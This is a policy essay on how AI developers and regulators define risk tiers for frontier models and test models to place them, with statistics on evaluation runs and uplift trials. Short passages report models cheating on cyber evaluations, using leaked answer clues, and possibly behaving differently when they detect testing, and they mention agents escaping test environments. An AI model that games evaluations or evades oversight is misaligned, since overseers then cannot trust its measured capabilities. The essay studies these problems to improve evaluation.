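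Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Its 2026 levels are CB-1, for known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. OpenAI draws a similar line between High and Critical. The distinction makes sense because attackers need different help in each case. Scientists have already described how known agents behave, so a would-be attacker mainly lacks skill, and a model that can patiently teach that skill is dangerous. A novel agent requires original research, so the danger comes from a model that can do research or speed up the work of people who can. A novel agent could also do more harm, because nobody has prepared a vaccine or treatment for it.

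OpenAI uses the same two levels for cyber. Across all its risk areas, High means abilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means abilities that could open a route with no precedent. In the 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches High in cyber if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given a general goal. Google DeepMind's cyber level takes the same form as its CBRN level, and a model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations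 as an area to investigate, without a formal threshold.

The same label can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft, which has four levels, and OpenAI both rate a model High if it gives people with a science education meaningful help in making a known weapon. But Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers to making even a known weapon for a low-skilled person, while OpenAI reserves Critical for novel threats and fully automated production. Microsoft's Low level also includes a model that does not respond to questions about CBRN attacks. Read literally, this lets a very capable model count as Low because its safeguards make it refuse.

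Current law mostly lets developers define their own tiers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. It allows several tiers but does not define any. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is somewhat stricter. Signatories must define measurable tiers in terms of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. This makes the developer define the next tier before it has a finished model and a commercial reason to define the tier differently. In METR's *safety security framework*, a sample policy, the developer uses test results, threat models, and the scale and probability of the harm to decide which risks are unacceptable.

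### Absolute ability, added risk and expected harm

A threshold can refer to what a model can do, to how much it adds to what attackers already have, or to how much harm it would probably cause. Company policies mix these approaches, sometimes in a single sentence.

#### Absolute ability

An absolute threshold describes what the model can do regardless of what else is available. OpenAI's clause on producing a biological threat without human involvement is an example. Among the companies, xAI and Magic rely most on numerical benchmark scores.

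This approach suits the lowest tier particularly well. Under METR's *pre frontier safety framework*, another template policy, a developer can treat its model as safe from catastrophic misuse while the model clearly trails a reference point, such as the most capable models of early 2024 or human experts, on tests that take little effort to run. If the model no longer clearly trails, the developer moves on to more thorough evaluations, so erring on the side of caution leads to little more than some extra testing.

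An absolute threshold is also predictable, because a competitor's release can't change whether a model meets it. But a benchmark score doesn't measure harm. If network defences improve, a model that was alarming when the drafters chose the score may become fairly harmless, but it will still meet the threshold.

#### Added risk

An added-risk threshold is defined by uplift over a baseline. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, which predate today's chatbots. Google DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as models improve, but they become more artificial every year, and testers have to recreate conditions that no real attacker faces.

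Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which seems to mean comparing it with whatever else exists, including other models. Suppose the threshold is a 5-percentage-point increase in a novice's chance of success, and each new model adds 2 points to what the previous one offered. No model crosses the threshold, yet after five releases the novice's chance has risen by 10 points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. A fixed baseline is better for a legal threshold.

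#### Expected harm

The third approach estimates how much harm the model would add on average:

added harm per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

In a hypothetical version of the pathogen example, there are 100 attempts a year and the model raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The expected number of successful attacks then rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, an increase of 0.2, or about one every five years. If each successful attack would kill 1,000 people, the model adds 200 expected deaths a year. A regulator could define tiers as ranges of that number.

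The calculation can include factors that a capability threshold leaves out. Suppose safeguards prevent nine in ten attackers from getting the model's help. Then 90 attempts have a 0.1% chance of success and 10 have a 0.3% chance, which gives 0.12 expected successes, and the model adds only 0.02. But the model might also lead 50 more people to try. Without safeguards, 150 attempts at 0.3% give 0.45 expected successes, so the model adds 0.35.

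The weakness of these calculations is their uncertain inputs. If the true number of attempts is 10, the model in the first calculation adds 20 expected deaths a year, and if it is 1,000, the model adds 2,000. Serious biological attacks are so rare that there is little data for choosing between these figures, and a developer that wanted a lower tier would have an incentive to argue for 10.

#### The Oxford convening on risk tiers

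The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss a common standard for tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and favours basing tiers on expected harm wherever modelling is possible. It defines risk tiers as categories of expected harm that fix the required response in advance. Nuclear safety and aviation already use estimates of likelihood and severity. In one illustration, society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but reject a 5% chance.

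Caputo and colleagues argue against relying on capability alone because an AI system's risk also depends on who uses it and what defences those users face. Capability tests can miss a model with uneven abilities, and they show only the minimum that a model can do. Estimating harm also shows whether a safeguard reduces the likelihood of an attack or its severity. In principle, the estimated harm can be compared with the model's benefits, though Caputo and colleagues concede that benefits are still hard to measure.

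Where the error bars are too wide, they recommend tiers based on scenarios. The top tier is a harmful scenario that happens in full, and lower tiers are partial versions of it. Capability thresholds are the last resort, for risks that don't suit scenarios either. This is almost the reverse of current practice, which relies mainly on capability thresholds.

Caputo and colleagues think cyber risk is well suited to numerical estimates. Security specialists can measure any increase in attacks against a long record of ordinary ones, and existing reporting systems would detect many AI-assisted attacks. Minor harms will probably come first, because models will exploit easy flaws in weak systems before hard ones in strong systems. A regulator could correct its estimates as these cases accumulate. It can't count on such warnings in biology, because the first successful attack might be catastrophic.

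Expected harm is probably more useful for setting a threshold than for applying it. A regulator could estimate, with wide margins of error, how much an ability would add to expected harm, and use the estimate to decide where to set the threshold. The rule itself would then name an ability that a tester can check, such as guiding a novice through a harmless procedure that resembles the dangerous one. Developers would still argue about the number of attackers, but only when the regulator wrote the rule, not before every release.

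Stelling and colleagues make a similar recommendation, which they take from earlier work on risk management. They want developers to pair each measurable indicator of risk with a measurable standard that safeguards must meet if the model reaches that indicator, and to justify each pair with risk modelling.

### Scoring the companies' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who then worked at or with the French non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve published company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, giving a quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed grades from A to F on seven criteria, but did not apply them to any company.

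The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of its competitors' best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
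| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Tier definitions fall mainly under the last row, where even the best practices combined score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while methods for analyzing AI risk are still being developed. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The definitions in the earlier table have the same problem. OpenAI's "meaningful" and Anthropic's "significantly" could each describe help that raises a novice's chance of success by 2 percentage points or by 20.

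Most companies also scored close to zero on finding risks they had not already listed. Many use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell later whether they kept their word. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A precise threshold is easier to violate than a vague one, so the law gives companies some reason to stay vague unless the state also sets a minimum standard of precision.

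The scores warrant caution, partly because the criteria come from a risk-management framework by Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and others, and both men are also on the scoring team. The framework compares AI companies with industries that have decades of practice, and a different team might have chosen other criteria or weights. The scores also measure which commitments a company has written down, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Anthropic's 34% predates its 2026 rewrite. It is harder to call the peer ceiling unrealistic, because every practice that counts towards it already appears in at least one AI company's written commitments.

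### The proposal for a government hazard scale

The obvious remedy for a dozen incompatible sets of tiers is a single set written by a government. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which proposes one, circulated in the United States in November 2026. It is unsigned, so it is unclear whose political support it has.

Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST and its partners would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for implementing them. Federal examiners stationed inside the leading companies would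 check that safeguards match each model's level, and defence contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties.

The proposed scale is modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels. The proposal does not yet define its own levels. It leaves open how many there should be, which attackers they should refer to and what baseline they should use.

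Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had proposed something similar on 7 October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, she wants NIST to develop risk-based standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, with independent audits before release. Her list of risks includes autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments.

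A common scale would make models comparable and take the choice of threshold away from the companies that sell them, but six months is a short time to build one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a different federal blueprint, warns that the necessary evaluation methods and certified assessors do not yet exist and will take years to develop. Agencies could probably publish a first set of definitions in six months by adapting the companies' own, but reliable tests for placing models in the levels would take longer.

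#### How far the analogy holds

Biosafety levels are based on fairly stable properties. A known virus in a laboratory freezer will be about as infectious next year as it is today. Viruses mutate, and scientists can alter them, but a laboratory can sequence a sample and see what has changed.

A model can become more capable after release if people give it better tools or train it further. Suppose, for illustration, that a model completes 20% of a set of difficult intrusion tasks unaided. With tools that let it run programs and check its own work, it completes 45%, and after further training on similar tasks, 60%. If the threshold is 50%, the model is below it at release but may be above it a few months later, even if the developer releases nothing new. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that safeguards may need updating when the tools around a model improve, even if the model stays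 the same.

The drafters of a hazard scale could allow for some of this by defining each level for a model with the best tools and training that an attacker could plausibly add, and by setting the threshold lower to leave a margin for tools that nobody has built yet. In the example, the developer would have to treat the model as above the threshold from the start. OpenAI's Critical level already does some of this, since it covers a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" to produce a biological threat. The drawback is that some developers will have duties because of abilities that nobody ever elicits.

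The nuclear precedent fits rather better because the Energy Department assigns its categories to facilities, largely according to how much radioactive material they hold, so a facility's category can change when its stock changes. An AI scale could similarly cover a model together with its tools, safeguards and the people who can use it, and the developer would have to reclassify it when any of these changed. But testers have to infer a model's ability from the tasks they see it complete, whereas inspectors can measure radioactive material directly.

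## Testing a model to place it in a tier

A model's tier depends partly on which tasks testers choose, what tools they give the model and how many attempts they allow. Models that do well on a quick screening test go through full elicitation, then tasks that resemble a real attack and, if the danger is that the model could help people cause harm, trials with volunteers. Somebody then has to use the results to choose a tier, leave a margin for what the tests missed, and write down the reasons.

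### Screening

A typical screening test is a set of questions or short exercises that a computer can mark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, describes a biology test with 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures. Scientists with doctorates wrote the questions from procedures they had used themselves, so that a model could not find the answers online. Twelve other experts then took the test. OpenAI set an indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.4%.

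A high score means only that testers can't yet call the model harmless, because a model that answers questions well may still be unable to get a novice through a procedure. A low score is more useful, provided that the model actually answered. Astra's score on this test rises to 63.5% after OpenAI adjusts for refusals, and a capable model with stricter refusal training could score low enough to land in the lowest tier.

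Tests also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. Every current frontier model has solved all the basic ones since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, while the older GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% (scores from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The basic tasks can still identify a weak model, but they can't show which strong models belong in the top tier. OpenAI has retired the tests it used for its High cyber level for this reason. A law that named a particular benchmark would need a quick way to replace it.

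### Elicitation

To begin elicitation, the developer removes the model's safeguards by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and switching off the filters around it. Testers then add tools and enough computing power to use them.

A model's test results can depend heavily on how much computing power it is allowed to use during the test, which developers measure in tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the institute's short cyber tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could complete tasks that take a human expert about 40 minutes four times out of five. With a limit of 50 million, it could do the same for tasks that take an expert about 4 hours. If a scheme set its threshold at two-hour tasks, this model would fall below or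 above it depending on the token limit the tester chose.

AISI advises plotting the score against the token budget. While the curve is still rising, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and only a flat curve suggests that testers have found the model's limit. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, probably because the models had no way to check their work. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was generous last year may be too small now. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for these tests.

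AISI had good reasons to keep the 2.5-million-token cap when it measured how fast models were improving. It wanted to compare new models with old ones, and without the cap, recent models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate the length of task they could handle. A cap suits a study of trends, but a test that places a model in a tier should allow at least the budget a plausible attacker would spend, which is not much. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models. At that price, a billion tokens would cost about $850.

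Even a specialist institute doesn't always elicit a model's full capabilities. AISI says it probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models in that comparison because it didn't tune its set-up to them.

### What outside testers can see and do

Outside evaluators can elicit only what the developer's terms allow. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

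| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions and tasks to it before release, including to versions without refusal training; read its written reasoning; switch filters on and off | System prompt, safeguards and how well they perform, dangerous topics in the training data, brief statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
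| AL2 | Train it further on their own data; change how it selects each word; see the probabilities behind its choices and the filters' responses | Detailed test methods and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter its internal calculations; train it towards goals they define; examine the filters separately | Full internal test reports, contents of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or cases where release depends on the result |

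The extra access at AL2 lets testers see the probability a model gives to the correct answer, such as 30%, with one query instead of estimating it from many. It also lets them train the model further, which can bring out abilities that refusals or poor prompting hide. At AL3, testers can look for signs that a model is holding back an ability.

AL1 can show that a model is dangerous, since one convincing demonstration is enough. It is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A tiered scheme could therefore reasonably accept AL1 results as grounds for moving a model up, but require AL2 before letting a model close to a threshold stay in the lower tier.

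Developers worry about leaks because a tester who sees the model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and some of its design, and a helpful-only version could assist an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and logging what testers do, and they consider AL2 clearly feasible today. In practice, testing has often fallen short of AL1, at least in the time allowed. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about a week, testers can run existing tests but can seldom build new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

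### A simulated attack on a company network

Short tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test whether a model can chain together the dozens of steps in a real intrusion. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone, with up to 100 million tokens per run. No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

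In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 runs, the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the earlier version had never completed.

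By August, several models had completed the network. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed the network in 1 of 10 runs and reached step 17 on average. CAISI (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had also completed it by then, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 runs.

| Model | Reported | Runs completed | True success rates that fit the result | Source |
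|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–26% | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 9–61% | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 9–61% | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 30–85% | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | August 2026 | 1 of 10 | 1–39% | CAISI |
| Best closed model (not named) | August 2026 | 7 of 10 | 39–91% | CAISI |

The ranges are calculated from the number of runs, and each end is a one-sided 95% bound.

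The simulated network is easier than most real ones. Nobody defends it, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to the end. A success therefore supports the claim that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside. It doesn't show whether the model meets a definition such as OpenAI's Critical level, which refers to well-defended targets.

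To place a model in a tier, testers need to try it on real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests that gave models current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group, Elite. On Irregular's older, narrower tasks the two models were much closer, and both evaded detection about half the time. The harder tests revealed a jump in ability that the easier ones had largely hidden.

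### What a few runs can establish

Ten runs are few, and the arithmetic for a model that fails all of them is simple. If a model has a chance p of success on each run, and the runs are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers can exclude, with 95% confidence, any p for which that probability is below 5%. The largest rate they can't exclude is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

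A model that never succeeds in ten runs may still have a true success rate of about 26%, the upper limit at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259). To exclude a rate of 5% at the same confidence, testers need 59 runs without a success, because 0.95^n first falls below 0.05 at n = 59. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 runs. As an approximation, n runs without a success exclude rates above 3/n.

A score of zero on Irregular's Elite challenges may be weak evidence that a model can't solve such targets, because there are only seven of them, according to OpenAI. If the seven are a fair sample, a model that fails them all could still be able to solve about 35% of similar targets.

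Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can try again. With a 5% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). At AISI's price per run, they would cost about $1,700. On a live network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, but the attacker can move on to another company.

Suppose a scheme moves a model into a higher tier once it can complete the simulated network in 25% of runs. If the regulator has to show with 95% confidence that a model is above the threshold, the model that finished 7 times and the newer Mythos Preview both qualify. The first version does not, although it finished in 30% of its runs, because a true rate of 9% could have produced the same result. If the developer instead has to show that its model is below the threshold, none of the models in the table succeeds, not even Opus 4.6. A model that fails all ten runs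 could still have a true rate of 26%, so ten runs are too few to show this for any model. Unless the law also fixes the number of runs, its choice of who bears the burden of proof may decide the outcome before any testing.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 times and the older version 3 times, but two models that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least 3 in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which is better evidence of improvement.

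Developers can afford more runs in cyber testing. Fifty-nine runs at $85 each cost about $5,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model, though people still have to review what the model did. AISI has released a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. The stopping rule must be based on precision, because a developer that can stop when it likes the score will usually get a favorable one.

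Extra runs don't make up for a lack of variety, because 59 runs on one network show only how the model performs on that network. The first Mythos Preview got stuck in an ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower and never reached the industrial controls that the simulation was meant to test, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack such controls. Running 20 tests on each of several different networks would probably be a better use of the money than running 100 on one.

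### Trials with people

A model's biological capabilities are harder to test than its cyber capabilities. Researchers can run a full cyber attack on a simulated network, but Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that "you can't test biology end to end". Because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, they give them a harmless procedure that needs similar skills and compare those who have a model with those who don't.

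*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest published trial when it appeared. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Everyone could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who marked the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

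The main measure was completing three tasks that together model the production of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference could also be due to chance, since it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

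Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a modest hindrance, no effect or a large benefit. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

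A regulator might set its threshold at an uplift of 5 percentage points in a novice's chance of completing the whole sequence. The pooled model estimates that novices were 1.32 times as likely to complete the sequence with AI, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6% who succeeded without AI, this gives an uplift of about 2 points, with a range from minus 2 to plus 9. The best estimate is below the threshold, but the trial can't rule out an uplift well above it.

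The trial supports even fewer conclusions about the models of late 2026. Its participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the end and Opus 4.1 in the final week. Newer models probably help more, but we can't calculate how much from the trial. The participants may not have made full use of the older models either. They had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the success rates may be higher than a novice working alone would achieve.

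The trial was also too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds at the completion rates it found. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, which is nearly six times as many people in total as this trial had.

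Trials of that size can't fit into the thirty days before release that President Trump's voluntary order provides. They are more useful for calibrating quicker tests. Every year or two, a government could run a large trial on a recent model, compare how much the model helped participants with its scores on the quicker tests, and use that comparison to place new models until the next trial. The relationship may not hold for very different models, but developers currently have few better methods. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also points out a gap in laboratory trials. Most biological tests cover designing and producing a pathogen, and researchers know less about whether AI helps with the logistics of an attack.

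### From results to a tier

OpenAI's placement of Astra shows that choosing a tier still takes considerable judgement after the tests are done. In cyber tests, OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break into a browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws and broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt its attack to the official version. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, whose definition refers to "many" hardened systems. The published evidence for "many" is limited, but it is reasonable to allow a safety margin by treating two serious successes as a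 sign of more.

OpenAI placed Astra below Critical in biology. The model fell short of the provisional thresholds on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for that level. For example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, and 0.528 against 0.600 on predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble properly. OpenAI based three of the four thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them is difficult. The shortfall of about 0.07 on the virus-shell test is reassuring only if the threshold is accurate to within that amount, and nobody knows whether it is.

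Test scores can understate or overstate a model's capability. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Other problems make a model look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100% on one public cyber test, but OpenAI suspects that some of the vulnerabilities were already in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. It also retired a biology test after finding that some versions of the model had picked up a clue to the answer from the name of a setting in the test software. AISI has found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

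#### The costs of each mistake

How wide the margin should be depends on what each mistake costs. If P is the probability that a model really belongs in the higher tier, L the cost of placing such a model too low and H the cost of placing a harmless one too high, then the higher tier is the better choice when

P × L > (1 − P) × H

Suppose that placing a dangerous model in the lower tier is 20 times as bad as placing a safe one in the higher tier. A model then belongs in the higher tier whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 1/21, or about 5%. Suppose also that testers initially think it equally likely that the model is dangerous and completes 20% of attacks, or is safe and completes none. If it fails its first ten attempts, the probability that it is dangerous drops to about 10%, so it still belongs in the higher tier. After 20 straight failures the probability is about 1%,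 and the lower tier is justified. If the first mistake were only five times as bad as the second, the cut-off would be 1/6, or about 17%, and ten failures would have been enough.

Placing a model in too low a tier exposes people to attacks that heavier duties might have prevented. If the developer hosts the model, it can add safeguards after discovering the mistake, although some harm may already have occurred. It can't add them to weights that people have downloaded, which is a reason for a wider safety margin when placing models whose weights will be released.

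Placing a model in too high a tier does less dramatic harm than placing it too low, but it harms people who have done nothing wrong. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told the Financial Times, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that the information used to create a bioweapon also helps to create an antidote or a vaccine. As a precaution, Anthropic's Fable model already passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, so legitimate researchers get weaker help. In cybersecurity, restricting a model prevents many defenders from using it to find flaws in their own systems. Unnecessary full tests also take up the time of the few people qualified to run them.

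A ratio of 20 to 1 seems low for biology, where a single mistake could lead to an epidemic, and may be too high for cyber, where defenders gain from the same ability and victims can usually recover. A scheme has no reason to use the same ratio in both fields. The ratio is as much a political choice as a technical one, so legislators or an accountable regulator should set it, not the testers or the developer.

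### The written record

The record of a placement has to be detailed enough for another tester to repeat the work and find any mistakes. It should identify the exact version of the model, since AISI found a marked difference between two versions of Mythos Preview within about a month. It should also state which safeguards were off, what tools and token budget the model had, how many runs testers made, how many succeeded, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. For outside tests, it should include the testers' level of access. Testers should record the threshold and the planned number of runs before they start, because it's easy to justify a different threshold once they know the score.

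Finally, the record should give the reasons for the decision, including any result that pointed the other way, such as Irregular's report that it saw no successful attack on a hardened target. Some errors will still get through, as when OpenAI configured some of Astra's health tests wrongly. It corrected the scores almost three weeks after release and noted the change at the top of the document. Some details, such as the prompts that defeat a safeguard, would help attackers, so OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and publishes a summary.

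## Lower tiers: publishing and reporting test results

Most outsiders never see the full record of how a developer assigned a model to a tier, so they have to rely on what the developer publishes. The lightest duties in a graduated scheme cover what the developer must publish or report, and whether anyone checks it.

### What a bare score hides

Suppose a developer announces that its new model completed 0% of simulated attacks on a company network. A fuller record of those tests might look like this.

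| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-3, version of 12 October 2026, the version later released |
| Task | Full takeover of a simulated network of 20 machines, with no defenders |
| Tools | Command line, programming environment, standard network scanner |
| Elicitation | 60 hours of staff work on prompts and tools; no further training |
| Threshold, set before testing | 25% of runs with safeguards off |
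| Safeguards on, 50 million tokens per run | 0 of 40 runs: 0% (0–7%) |
| Safeguards off, 5 million tokens per run | 2 of 40 runs: 5% (1–15%) |
| Safeguards off, 50 million tokens per run | 12 of 40 runs: 30% (18–44%) |

The ranges in brackets are the true success rates that fit each result, worked out by the same method as for AISI's simulated network.

All three scores are accurate, but the 0% mainly reflects the refusals and filters. If someone gets around those or steals the weights, the 30% matters far more. The 5% is also below the threshold, but only because of a token limit that an attacker could easily raise.

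Even the 30% result doesn't settle which tier the model belongs in, because the true rate could be above or below 25%. Readers can judge this uncertainty only if the developer publishes the number of runs, since three successes in ten would also be 30% but would leave a much wider range for the true rate.

### Voluntary publication

Voluntary publication costs little and needs no registration or compliance department, so a start-up or university group can manage it, and the format can change as the tests do. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, California's legislature found that major developers had made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice before any law required it. But it also found that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

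The main weakness of publishing test results is that developers can choose which ones to publish. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attacks, and its developer tests it in five batches of ten runs. The chance that a batch contains at most one success is 0.7^10 + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9, or about 15%. The chance of getting at least one such batch in five is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56%. More often than not, the developer could publish a genuine success rate of 10% or less from one batch and leave out the other four.

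A developer can also stop publishing when its results become alarming, which is when outsiders most need them. Voluntary publication therefore suits models far below any threshold, where developers have little to hide and small ones make a real saving, but it is much weaker evidence about a model near a threshold.

### A legal duty to publish

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

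For each new or substantially modified model, a large developer also publishes summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information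 that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This matches the stricter baseline for uplift, which also leaves out rival chatbots.

The duty to publish results is looser, because the statute requires "summaries" and sets no format. A developer might argue that the 0% in the example is enough. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that knew of the 30% would risk violating the law by publishing only the 0%. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the developer could still argue that its statement qualified. The civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must publish its short report but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

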